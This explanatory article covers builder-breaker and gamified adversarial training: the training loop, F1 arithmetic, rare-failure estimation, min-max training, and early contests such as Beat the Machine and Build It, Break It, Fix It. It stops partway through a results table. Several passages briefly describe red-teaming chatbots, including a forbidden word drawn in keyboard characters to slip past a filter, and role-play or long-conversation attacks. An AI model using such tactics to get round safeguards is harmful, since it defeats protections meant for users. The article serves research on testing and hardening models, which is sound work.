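# Builder-breaker and gamified adversarial training of machine learning systems

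## How a model is trained against people who try to break it

Builder-breaker training improves a machine learning model by training it on mistakes that someone has deliberately searched for. The builder produces the model, and the breaker looks for inputs on which it fails. The builder adds those failures to the training data, retrains the model and gives it back to the breaker, usually several times. In many versions the breakers earn points or money for each failure, which is why people call the method gamified. Researchers first used it on programs that sort web pages and messages, and later on chatbots.

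Much of the early work concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a message "offensive" or "safe". Its behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses examples that people have already labeled and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels.

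Those examples come from a particular source, such as the discussion pages of Wikipedia. Statisticians call this source the training distribution. The test distribution is the source of the inputs later used to evaluate the model. In the textbook case the two are the same. A developer sets aside a random tenth of the examples, trains the model on the rest and counts its errors on the unseen tenth. A low count is good evidence that the model will do well on further inputs from the same source, but much weaker evidence about inputs from anywhere else. A person trying to slip an insult past a filter has good reason to write something unlike the training data. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, trace a model's high-confidence errors to this kind of mismatch between the training and test distributions.

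### The loop

Written as a short algorithm, with $D_0$ for the labeled examples at the start, the method runs as follows.

1. **Train.** The builder fits a model to $D_0$.
2. **Attack.** Breakers submit inputs that they expect the current model to get wrong.
3. **Judge.** A judge decides the right answer for each input, and so whether the break counts.
4. **Add.** The builder puts the accepted breaks of round $t$, with their correct labels, into the data: $D_t = D_{t-1} \cup B_t$.
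5. **Retrain.** The builder fits a new model to $D_t$.
6. **Repeat** from step 2 against the new model.

Steps 4 and 5 together are the fix step, and one pass of attack and repair is called a round. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop like this in which crowdworkers, as the breakers, attacked a classifier for offensive messages. The breaker can also be a hired expert or a second model.

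The judge may be a person, a vote, a program or a model. The whole procedure depends on it, because a wrong verdict becomes a wrong label in the training data. Model judges are cheap but have known faults. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that many of them count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the reply is harmless. They add that a defense whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still fail on exactly the inputs that the judge gets wrong.

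The fooling rate is the share of a breaker's attempts that the model gets wrong and the judge accepts as valid. If it falls from one round to the next, the model may have improved or the breakers may have run out of ideas. In adversarial data collection, researchers ask people to write examples that a live model gets wrong, while in standard data collection they ask for the same kind of examples with no model to fool. Experiments use standard collection as the control because a thousand extra examples might improve a model however they were collected.

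"Builder-breaker" also names a method of theoretical research on AI alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents it as a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker constructs a counterexample to it. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, can reject most proposals without training a model, because it is dissatisfied with an algorithm as soon as it sees a plausible story of how the algorithm would fail.

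### Precision, recall and F1

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, describe a firm that screens web pages for hate speech, so that advertisers do not find their ads beside it. Less than 0.1% of pages contain any. Take 0.1% as the figure, and suppose the classifier gets 5% of each class wrong. (The paper prints "95% error rate", an evident slip for 95% accuracy.) In a random sample of 20,000 pages, the expected counts are these:

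| | Flagged as hateful | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Benign pages | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

The classifier is right on 19,000 of the 20,000 pages, an accuracy of 95%. A program that passed every page would score higher, at 99.9%, because accuracy mostly measures performance on the common class when the other class is rare.

Precision and recall avoid this by concentrating on the rare class. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are hateful, here 19 out of 1,018, or 1.9%. Recall is the share of hateful pages that the classifier flags, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

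$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the table, this comes to about 3.7%. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts, so a program scores poorly if it flags everything (perfect recall, very low precision) or flags only one certain case. The program that passes every page has an F1 of zero.

Dinan and colleagues use the F1 of the offensive class as their main score because an average over both classes can hide differences in how well models detect offensive comments. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments they started from were offensive. They compared a simple classifier that averages word vectors with one built on BERT, a large pretrained language network. The two scored 94.8% and 96.7% on an F1 averaged over both classes and weighted by how common each class is, but 71.4% and 83.4% on the offensive class alone.

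An F1 score also depends on the mix of classes in the test set. If the same classifier, still wrong on 5% of each class, is tested on data of which 10% is hateful, its precision rises to 68% and its F1 to 79%. Comparing F1 scores from test sets with different class proportions is therefore risky.

### Why ordinary testing misses rare errors

The most serious error in the table is the single hateful page that the classifier passed as benign. Someone inspecting pages at random has to look at about 20,000 to find it, and will come across about 1,000 false alarms on the way. Restricting the search to pages that the classifier passed barely helps, since 18,982 of them remain. Reliable labels often need more than one reader per page, which multiplies the work. Although the error is proportionally rare, a filter with these error rates lets through about 50,000 hateful pages for every billion it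 handles.

Such errors also usually go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. A bank learns that its fraud detector failed when a cardholder complains about a fraudulent charge, but Attenberg and colleagues observe that a firm usually never finds out about a hateful page its model missed.

To save time, reviewers often inspect the inputs about which the model is least certain. This finds more errors per hour, but most are borderline cases that the model's low confidence had already flagged. Attenberg and colleagues call these "known unknowns". "Unknown unknowns" are cases where the model is confident but wrong, and a search for low-confidence inputs tends to miss them. Attenberg's team paid people to find these cases, with larger rewards for mistakes the model made more confidently.

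Language models have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing some harmful output, the chance of at least one such output in $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

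Suppose every $p_i$ is one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries then has about a 0.1% chance of showing the failure, while a million queries have a 63% chance. The test will almost certainly miss the failure even if its queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

Testing a model on larger samples of realistic traffic helps, but it can still miss rare behaviors. OpenAI announced in June 2026, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, that it had begun to preview candidate models on realistic conversation contexts, in addition to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures. The technology site AlgeriaTech reports that these previews cannot reliably detect behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

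A breaker can find failures far rarer than that because a breaker does not sample at random. For the same reason, the search reveals little about how often failures occur. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, explain that automated red-teaming shifts its sampling toward prompts that succeed, and so shows where a model fails but not how probable the failure is. Similarly, if crowdworkers fool a filter on 30% of their tries, we cannot infer how many ordinary messages it gets wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) partly supports this. Simulated deployment gave better estimates of real failure rates than a set of challenging prompts did in six of nine categories of disallowed content.

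A search for rare failures can also estimate their probability. Eshra and colleagues sample prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, sample again near the ones they kept, and repeat. They then multiply the fractions kept at each stage, so keeping one in ten at each of three stages gives a probability of one in a thousand. This estimate holds only for the artificial distribution of prompts they start from, and they warn against reading it as a rate among real users.

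### Training as a minimum of a maximum

Researchers who work on image classifiers have a compact way of writing the contest between builder and breaker. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small over $n$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary alter each example first:

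$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the breaker may make. For images, it often allows each pixel to shift by at most 8/255 of its range, which is hard to see. The inner maximum is the attack, in which the breaker picks the permitted change $\delta_i$ that gives the largest loss for each example. The outer minimum is the training, in which the builder picks the parameters that make the average of those largest losses as small as possible. If the largest loss for an example is small, no permitted change to that example can fool the model.

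For a neural network, however, nobody can in general compute that maximum exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks. Breakers approximate it using the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel to raise the loss. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the simplest attack takes one step:

$$x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. A stronger one, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and moves the image back inside the permitted set whenever it strays out. The fix step consists of training on the altered images with their original labels. In this setting a round can be as short as a single update of the parameters.

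To test how close the approximation comes, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept reaching peaks of similar height. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks could exist. The breaker's result is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that a model is safe.

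The training helped. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly, and their network for small color photographs classified 46% correctly. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, lists adversarial training among the three main classes of defense that have held up, and says that stronger attacks during training produce more resilient models. It also says that adversarial training requires heavy computation and usually causes some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

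This scheme works poorly for text. A pixel can be made very slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed by such a small amount, so a gradient gives much less guidance about what to try next. The breaker has to choose among whole words or word fragments, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) stresses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of length 20.

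A second difficulty is that the size of a change to text doesn't reliably show whether its meaning has changed. A faint change to a photograph of a dog leaves a photograph of a dog, so the old label still applies and a computer can generate training examples without a person to label them. But inserting "not" into a sentence may flip the correct label, and large changes can leave the meaning intact. NIST gives the example of a forbidden word drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters, which gets harmful information out of a chatbot that blocks the same word in plain type. The two prompts are far apart if measured by the number of altered characters, but a reader takes them to mean the same thing. For chatbots, it is hard even to say what $\mathcal{S}$ should contain because, as Rando and colleagues argue, a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt.

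This is why so much builder-breaker work on language has relied on people. A person can write a fluent insult without rude words, and can usually tell whether a rewording keeps the meaning. In the formula's terms, the permitted set becomes anything a person can type and a judge will accept, and the maximum becomes the best of the person's attempts. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that handwritten attacks still outperformed automated ones at finding a language model's worst failures, using tactics such as role-play and long conversations that are hard to express as an optimization problem.

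## How early games and contests rewarded breakers

People who search for a model's failures tend to look for the kinds that are rewarded. The organizers of such a search must decide in advance how much to reward a failure, who confirms it, and what happens when two people find the same one. Three projects between 2011 and 2017 made different choices, and each had trouble with at least one of them.

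### Beat the Machine

*Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) describes an earlier scheme that paid online workers to find example web pages for a classifier's training data. The scheme suited rare kinds of content, but the workers had no reason to look for anything new. Eventually they sent in pages much like those already collected, and the classifier stopped improving. It still did very well on held-out examples because those came from the same narrow collection.

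Beat the Machine, a game that Attenberg and colleagues presented in 2011, paid workers to find pages that the classifier mislabeled. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In the first version, they earned 1 cent for every five page addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had mislabeled. To make cheating harder, the researchers separately recruited trusted people to judge the submissions.

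This version was too slow to work as a game. Workers waited from a few minutes to a few hours for a judge to read their pages, so they couldn't tell whether they were playing well. The researchers therefore began showing workers the classifier's classification immediately. A worker who disagreed with it could submit the page and receive provisional points, which turned into cash if a judge agreed with the worker.

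Workers then sent in harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful, but the researchers wanted hateful pages that it passed as benign. These false alarms were much easier to find. Hate speech is so rare that they made up most of the classifier's visible mistakes, and a worker only had to look through the pages it had flagged. Some workers also cheated by submitting random addresses and insisting every time that the classifier was wrong.

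To deal with both problems, the researchers split the game into two tasks. Workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier had passed in the first task, and only for harmless pages that it had flagged in the second. If a worker on the first task submitted a page that the classifier had unambiguously labeled as hateful, the system could reject it without a judge, because the classifier had not missed it.

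The final version also tied the reward for a mistake to the classifier's confidence. A mistake made with close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one made with 75% confidence earned proportionally less. Workers got a small bonus even for some pages that the classifier labeled correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page to which it gave only a 60% chance of being hateful.

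Attenberg and colleagues tried this version on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with the usual method of checking such systems, stratified random sampling, which divides the range of confidence scores into equal bands and draws the same number of pages from each. Stratified sampling finds more errors than plain random sampling because it picks up many pages about which the classifier is unsure. The hate speech classifier was wrong about 9% of the sampled pages and 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%.

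These percentages somewhat overstate the game's success. Workers saw how the classifier labeled a page before submitting it and could drop the pages it got right, so the figures exclude failed attempts and search time. But the kind of error matters more here than the number, since sampling only low-confidence pages would raise the yield without finding any unknown unknowns. A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had labeled benign with 100% confidence, while most of the errors found by sampling were near misses.

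#### Were the errors systematic?

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the classifier's confident mistakes had anything in common, since a builder could learn little from unrelated ones. They took the pages on which workers had beaten the classifier and trained a new model on some of them to separate the offensive pages the classifier had passed from the harmless ones it had flagged. The new model did well on the rest, which would be unlikely if the mistakes were unrelated. This suggests that the old classifier had missed whole areas of content.

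The researchers then repeated the exercise with the pages from stratified sampling. The resulting model was less accurate, as one would expect if those pages were hard to classify. Models trained on one collection also did poorly on the other, so the two methods found different kinds of error.

The first result may have another cause. Ipeirotis reports that once workers found a hole in the classifier, they kept returning to it, and gives multilingual pornography as an example. If many workers submitted similar pages, a model trained on some of them would easily recognize the rest. The errors would still be systematic, but their coherence would partly reflect the workers' habits, so it would be weak evidence of how many separate holes the classifier had.

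#### Training on the errors

In their paper, Attenberg and colleagues leave open how to repair the classifier once its errors are found. They warn that giving extra weight to a model's biggest mistakes can be catastrophic for learning, much as a few extreme points can pull a straight line away from the rest of the data. But they also note that boosting, a well-known training method, gains a great deal by concentrating on examples the current model gets wrong. Ipeirotis says more bluntly in the slides that the team could not add the errors to the existing classifier without making it perform worse. Later experiments on adversarial data collection studied this question with proper controls.

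The team found a more modest use for the errors, which was to train a model to recognize them and use it to warn the firm where the classifier was likely to be wrong. The model also allowed the team to change the rewards again. Workers now earned most for a confident mistake that the team could not already predict, less for a confident mistake of a known kind, and least for a page on which the classifier had low confidence. This gave workers a reason to look for new kinds of mistakes after they had found one.

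A later design gave workers more help with the search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning simple rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident predictions. Each worker sees one rule and tries to contradict it, so the search starts from an explicit guess about how the model works.

### Build It, Break It, Fix It

Most computer security contests test whether people can attack or defend hand-written programs, but not whether they can write secure ones. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest that tests both writing secure programs and breaking them. In three phases of about two weeks each, teams write a program to a published specification, attack one another's programs with full access to the source code, and then fix the bugs that others found in their own. There are separate prizes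 for building and breaking, and a team can compete for both.

In the spring 2015 contest, teams had to write a secure log for an imaginary art gallery, recording who entered and left each room. Someone who obtained the log file without the secret key was not supposed to be able to read or change it. Encrypting each entry separately made it faster to add new ones, but it let an attacker falsify the record by copying or reordering entries, even without being able to read them.

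#### The scores

A builder's total is the sum of a ship score and a resilience score. The ship score measures the program as delivered, before anyone attacks it. Each required test is worth $M$ points, for some constant $M$, and each optional test is worth $M/2$. Tests of speed or storage are worth up to $M$, according to the formula

$$M \times \frac{\text{worst} - v}{\text{worst} - \text{best}}$$

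where $v$ is the team's own result, "best" and "worst" are the extremes among all teams, and lower results are better.

The resilience score starts at zero and can only fall. Each distinct bug lowers the builder's score by $P$ points, where $P$ is $M/2$ for an ordinary error (such as a wrong answer to a query), $M$ for a crash in which the program misuses memory, and $2M$ for a security failure. Breakers earn points at the same rates, so a security failure earns them four times as many points as an ordinary error.

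If $N$ teams find the same bug, each receives $P/N$. This rewards teams for finding bugs that others miss and gives breaking teams little reason to share what they find. A builder also has no reason to help a friendly breaker, because the builder loses points for every reported bug. The organizers limit how many test cases a team may submit against any one program, which encourages breakers to examine many programs.

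*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal account of the contest, gives an example with three teams and $M = 50$. All three teams earn 250 points for passing the required tests, and only Team 2 earns another 25 for passing the optional one. Their programs run in 4, 5 and 9 seconds, which earns them 50, 40 and 0 points. Bugs S1 and S2 are security bugs worth 100 points each, and C1 is an ordinary error worth 25.

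| | Ship score | Bug against the team | Resilience score | Building total | Bugs found | Breaking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 300 | S1 | −100 | 200 | S2 | 100 |
| Team 2 | 315 | C1 | −25 | 290 | S1 | 50 |
| Team 3 | 250 | S2 | −100 | 150 | S1, C1 | 75 |

Team 2 wins the building prize. Team 1 wins the breaking prize with a single bug because no other team found it, while Teams 2 and 3 split the points for S1.

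#### The oracle and the fix phase

The contest needed very few human judges. A breaker submitted a test case, and a program ran it on the target and on a reference implementation that the organizers called the oracle. The test case counted only if the oracle passed and the target failed. For breaches of privacy, the breaker received a log file without its key and had to state what the log contained. The system then opened the file with the real key and compared its contents with the breaker's answer.

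An automatic judge of this kind can confirm that a program fails but can't determine whether two failures have the same cause, so the contest used a fix phase to identify duplicates. If a single repair made several failing test cases pass, the organizers treated them as one bug and gave the builder back the points for the duplicates. They checked by hand that each repair addressed only one flaw, since a builder could otherwise have bundled many repairs and called them one.

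In the example, the reports of S1 from Teams 2 and 3 would at first count as two bugs. Team 1 would lose 200 points, and the other two would earn 100 each. If Team 1 never made the repair, Team 3 would finish with 125 points for breaking and win the prize that goes to Team 1 in the table. A builder's choice of whether to repair its program could therefore change who won as a breaker.

#### What happened in the contests

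In spring 2015, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases. The oracle accepted 9,482 and rejected 15,314. Builders submitted 375 fixes, which dealt with 2,252 of the accepted test cases, about six per fix. The organizers rejected only 30 fixes and usually needed a minute or two to check one. One full-time person and two part-time judges ran the contest.

The design saved much labor, but most builders' scores were unreliable. The fixes covered less than a quarter of the accepted reports, and many teams repaired nothing. Those teams' resilience scores still counted the same bug several times, and breakers kept full points for duplicates. Ruef and colleagues concluded that they could not treat the resilience score as a good measure of code quality. They suspected that teams far from the lead skipped repairs because they had little to gain, and that students taking the contest as part of an online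 course stopped once they had enough points to pass.

For a third contest, in 2016, the organizers also offered prizes to some lower-ranked teams, with larger prizes for higher places. Parker and colleagues found that this did not increase the number of repairs. In a sample of teams from that contest, 38% fixed every bug and another 38% fixed none. They suggest copying a rule that seems to have worked better in a contest called Git-based CTF, where builders kept losing points for as long as a bug remained unrepaired.

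Breakers in the spring 2015 contest earned most of their points from ordinary errors, even though a security hole was worth four times as much. The log program had many commands and options that could contain small mistakes, and a team could report up to ten per program. For the fall contest, the organizers set a task with a simpler interface and cut the limit to five, and security bugs then made up a larger share of the points.

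The 2016 contest had the opposite problem. Breakers made ordinary errors look like security failures, which earned a higher reward, by getting the target's data out of sync with the oracle's. The organizers noticed only after the contest. They reclassified these bugs for their analysis, but Parker and colleagues acknowledge that breakers might have spent more time on real security holes if the rules had been right from the start.

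The contests also showed that a program could score well before the attacks and still be insecure. Teams that wrote in C or C++ had ship scores about 113 points higher than teams using languages such as Java and Go, mainly because their programs ran faster. But the odds that someone would find a security bug in a C or C++ program were about 11 times as high, according to Parker and colleagues' statistical model.

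In the later analysis of all three contests, teams whose own programs had qualified in the building phase found about four more security bugs in other teams' programs than teams that had not qualified, after adjusting for team size and differences between contests. Ruef and colleagues think that building a system teaches people how similar systems can fail. However, the estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.1 to 7.9), and qualifying was not significantly associated with the overall breaking score. The comparison also does not show that building caused the difference. Of the 108 breaking teams in the 2015 contests, 93 had qualified as builders, and 12 of the other 15 had tried to qualify and failed, so they may have been weaker programmers.

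Ruef and colleagues state that breakers are not guaranteed to find every defect. Breakers may lack time or skill, they may give some programs less attention than others, and they may focus on easy bugs instead of hard ones. Automatic judging could also miss flaws. In the fall 2015 contest, teams wrote a cash machine and a bank that communicated over a network, and breakers could intercept the messages. If the programs froze, automatic judging could not determine whether the builder's code was at fault or the breaker had blocked a message. The organizers therefore did not accept reports of freezes, and any such flaws went uncounted.

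### The Language Edition

At a workshop in 2016, the researcher Chris Dyer said that he could construct an example to defeat any language-processing model that had no built-in knowledge of linguistics, and most of the panel readily agreed. *Build It, Break It, The Language Edition* took this as a sign that something was wrong with the usual way of training and testing such models, and adapted the security contest to find out where they failed.

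*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reports the contest's results. In the main task, sentiment analysis, a program decides whether a sentence from a movie review is positive or negative. Builders trained their systems on 6,921 labeled sentences and published their predictions on 500 new ones. Breakers received another 500 sentences to build their attacks from, and could study the builders' predictions before submitting anything.

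#### Minimal pairs

Breakers had to submit each attack as a minimal pair, made up of one of the supplied sentences and a slightly edited version of it. The attack succeeded if the system labeled exactly one of the two sentences correctly.

For example, a breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" Both are positive, but a simple system might treat "mad" as a negative word. If the system gets the first sentence right and the second wrong, the breaker has learned something specific about it. If it gets both wrong, the breaker learns nothing from the edit and earns no credit. The rules advised breakers to ask what they could conclude if a system handled one sentence but not the other.

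In one successful pair, a breaker changed "emotional power" to "emotional pain" in a sentence that praised a director. Two systems that relied on individual words and short phrases switched from positive to negative, while three neural networks correctly stayed positive. Another neural network labeled both versions negative, so it did not count as broken.

#### Scoring

For a breaker $j$ who submits a set of pairs $D_j$ against $N$ systems, the score is

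$$\text{score}(j) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{acc}_i \times \frac{\text{break}(i, j)}{|D_j|}$$

Here $\text{acc}_i$ is the accuracy of system $i$ on the ordinary sentences that the builders labeled earlier, and $\text{break}(i, j)$ is the number of the breaker's pairs that broke it. If 40 out of 100 pairs break a system with 80% accuracy, that system contributes $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$ to the sum. If the same share of pairs breaks a system with 60% accuracy, it contributes only 0.24, so breakers gain more by breaking more accurate systems.

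The four breaking teams scored between 7.48 and 31.17 out of 100. The top two, from Utrecht University and Ohio State University, used linguistic strategies that included sarcasm, comparisons and facts about the world. A team from the University of Melbourne came third with a program that chose which words to change, while people checked the grammar and labels. The company VTeX came last. It trained a neural network to rewrite sentences and picked 100 of the results by hand. Four teams provide only weak evidence, but the ranking fits the view that people were better than programs at finding such weaknesses at the time.

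The six sentiment systems broke on similar shares of the pairs, from 24.39% to 28.57%. A system that guessed at random would break on about half. But a low share doesn't necessarily mean that a system is good, because a system that gets both sentences in a pair wrong doesn't break. The system with the lowest average F1 score, 0.457, broke on 25.96% of pairs. The system with the highest, 0.528, which its author had entered as a deliberately naive baseline, broke on 25.43%.

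#### Labels, participation and repair

The breakers supplied the correct labels for their own pairs, and the organizers later found some of these questionable. This is a serious weakness because a system that labels both sentences correctly is scored as broken if the breaker has mislabeled one. The organizers collected labels from crowdworkers, but only for teams to check against their own. They recommended that future contests ask outsiders to settle any label that a builder or a rival breaker disputes.

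One of the most successful pairs shows how hard it can be to label an edited sentence. The original sentence describes a film as bizarre, sometimes repulsive, and "a little too willing" to enjoy its own weirdness. The breaker changed the quoted phrase to "just willing enough" and labeled the new sentence positive, but all six systems classified it as negative. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the systems could not recognize the phrase's positive effect, and they do not list this pair among the doubtful ones. However, the edited sentence still describes the film as bizarre and sometimes repulsive, so a reader could reasonably label it negative too.

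Some pairs were also far from minimal. When a breaker had reordered most of a sentence, the organizers could see that a system had failed but not why. They asked for a clearer definition of a minimal pair and an outside check in future contests.

Few people took part. Outside teams submitted three sentiment systems, two of them from the same university, and the organizers added three more. In a parallel task on answering questions about who did what in a sentence, the organizers had to supply the only system, and one team tried to break it. Ettinger and colleagues blame the short timetable, which was especially hard on builders because they had to run their systems twice. Breakers had only a week between seeing the systems' predictions and submitting their pairs. The organizers also thought researchers might be reluctant to hand over their work for others to break, and suggested anonymous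 entries.

Builders ran their systems unchanged on the breakers' sentences, and the contest ended after the organizers scored the results, with no step for builders to fix their systems. The contest produced a public collection of difficult test sentences, but no evidence about whether training on them would have helped.

### What each scoring rule encouraged

Beat the Machine measured the seriousness of an error by the classifier's confidence, which a computer can calculate instantly. This directed workers toward the mistakes that ordinary checks miss. But confidence has little to do with harm, and a worker earned as much for a mildly offensive page as for a vicious one if the classifier's confidence was the same for both. The security contest set a fixed reward for each type of bug, which came closer to measuring harm. Breakers responded to the effort involved as well as the reward, and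 collected easy bugs when those were plentiful. The Language Edition did not vary rewards by seriousness. It encouraged breakers to look for small edits that would change a system's answer, or that should have changed it and didn't.

The rules also differed in how they treated repetition. The first rewards in Beat the Machine gave workers no reason to stop exploiting a weakness once they had found it. The security contest made duplicates less valuable, but could identify them only when builders made repairs. In the Language Edition, a hundred versions of one trick could score as well as a hundred different tricks. Because the score was a share of the pairs submitted, a breaker could raise it by leaving out riskier attempts.

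None of the three paid breakers according to how often an error would occur in ordinary use. Ipeirotis planned to measure how common each newly found kind of error was on the web and to pay more for the common ones. The organizers also never returned a repaired system to the breakers for another round, so they could not tell whether the repairs would have survived a new attack.

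## Scoring people by how well the agents they train perform

In 2017, researchers at Facebook tried a method called Mechanical Turker Descent, which did send the retrained model back to its workers, round after round. Each worker writes training examples for their own model, and the workers whose models perform best win a bonus, whereas the earlier games paid people for finding mistakes. *Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and reports a test of it with a text adventure game.

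The workers compete as teachers and do not need to be breakers. Knowing what the current model gets wrong helps them, because there is little point in teaching it what it can already do. But a worker who finds many failures and fixes none of them will lose.

### How a round works

Before the first round, the researchers set up a shared training set and a shared test set, either of which may be empty. Each round has four steps.

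1. Each of the $N$ workers writes a set of labeled examples. Worker $i$'s set is $D_i$.
2. A program trains one model per worker, $M_i$, on $D_i$ together with the shared training set. The learning algorithm is the same for everyone.
3. The program tests each model on the examples that the other workers wrote, and on the shared test set. Workers see a table of the scores, and those near the top earn a bonus.
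4. The program splits all the new examples at random between the two shared sets, and the next round begins.

Every new model starts with the pooled examples that earlier winners wrote, so someone who did badly in one round can still win the next.

If $T$ is the shared test set, worker $i$'s score is

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} |D_m| \, \text{Acc}(M_i, D_j) + |T| \, \text{Acc}(M_i, T)}{(N-1)\,|D_m| + |T|}$$

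Here $\text{Acc}(M, D)$ is the share of examples in $D$ that model $M$ gets right, $|T|$ is the number of examples in $T$, and $|D_m|$ is the size of the smallest set any worker wrote. The score is a weighted average of accuracies in which every rival's set has the same weight, regardless of its size.

In an invented case with three workers, Ana and Ben write 10 examples each, Cleo writes 20, and the shared test set has 20. The smallest set has 10 examples, so the denominator is $2 \times 10 + 20 = 40$.

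| | On Ana's examples | On Ben's examples | On Cleo's examples | On the shared test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's model | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.450 |
| Ben's model | 0.60 | – | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.425 |
| Cleo's model | 0.70 | 0.60 | – | 0.50 | 0.575 |

Ana's score, for instance, is $(10 \times 0.50 + 10 \times 0.40 + 20 \times 0.45)/40 = 0.45$. Cleo wins. All 20 of her examples help train her model, but they count as only 10 when the program scores Ana and Ben, so she can't dominate the test by writing more.

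### Easy examples, hard examples and collusion

Yang and colleagues argue that the formula discourages workers from submitting bad examples. Examples that are too easy teach the worker's own model nothing and raise rivals' scores. Examples that are too hard lower rivals' scores but take up space in the worker's training data without teaching the model anything useful. By this argument, the best examples are slightly beyond what the model can do.

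The first half is well supported. If Ana writes examples so easy that every model gets them right, Ben's score rises to 0.525 and Cleo's to 0.65, while Ana gains nothing.

Whether sabotage helps a worker depends partly on the number of workers. Suppose Ana writes examples that no model can get right. Ben's score falls to 0.275 and Cleo's to 0.40. Ana wins unless losing ten useful training examples lowers her own model's score below 0.40, so sabotage might well work with three workers. With 30 workers, the number in the experiment, her examples make up at most 1/29 of anyone else's score. If her rivals would otherwise have got 60% of them right, each rival's score falls by about two percentage points, and she gains on them only if her own score falls by less than that. This could happen in a late round, when ten examples add little to a large shared training set, although the shared test set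 has also grown by then, which reduces the effect on her rivals' scores.

Collusion works in a similar way. If Ana and Ben agree to write nearly identical examples, each one's model might get all of the other's examples right. Ana's score would rise to 0.575, level with Cleo's. With 30 workers, the same agreement would add at most 1.7 points to Ana's score. The researchers also grouped workers at random and gave them no way to contact each other. But the bonuses depended on rank, so a point or two could matter when scores were close, and a larger group of colluders would gain more. Workers did discuss the game on an outside forum, though Yang and colleagues report no collusion there. Their argument is based on the formula, and they did not test it by asking anyone to cheat.

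The formula also discourages unusual examples. A worker who teaches the model a rare turn of phrase gets credit only if the phrase appears in the test data. Beat the Machine rewarded confident errors most, so an example nobody else had thought of could earn the most. Yang and colleagues accept that workers have to settle on a common "language" of examples. They warn that in a richer task the workers' examples might differ so much that everyone scores badly, and suggest giving all workers the same subject area in each round. That would make the competition work better but would be a poor way to look for rare failures.

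### Teaching a dragon

In the experiment, each player trained a pet dragon to follow commands in English. Each example used a new, randomly arranged world with three locations, three characters, 14 objects and two containers. The player first typed up to four actions, such as "go forest" and "give blue ring to troll". They then typed "teach" and a command that should produce those actions, such as "walk to the forest and hand the blue ring to the troll". The model had to learn to turn the command into the actions. An answer counted as correct if it left the world in the right state, which a program could check.

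As players worked, the program ran the previous round's model on each new command and showed them whether the dragon already obeyed it. The instructions advised players to aim slightly above the dragon's current ability and to vary their wording, and noted that longer sequences were harder. Each round paid a total of $60 to 19 of the 30 workers: $13 for first place, $8 each for the next three, $3 each for the next four, and $1 each for places 9 to 19.

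The researchers compared four ways of collecting examples, each over five rounds. In ordinary paid collection, workers received a fixed payment for ten examples and saw no scores or model feedback. This cost the same in total as the competitions did with their bonuses included. The researchers then trained two kinds of model on the examples. The stronger one had some knowledge of the game built in, such as the fact that "give" takes both an object and a recipient. The weaker one was a general-purpose network that treated each action as a single symbol.

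| How the examples were collected | Accuracy, stronger model | Accuracy, weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method: at least 10 examples in up to 40 minutes | 0.418 | 0.261 |
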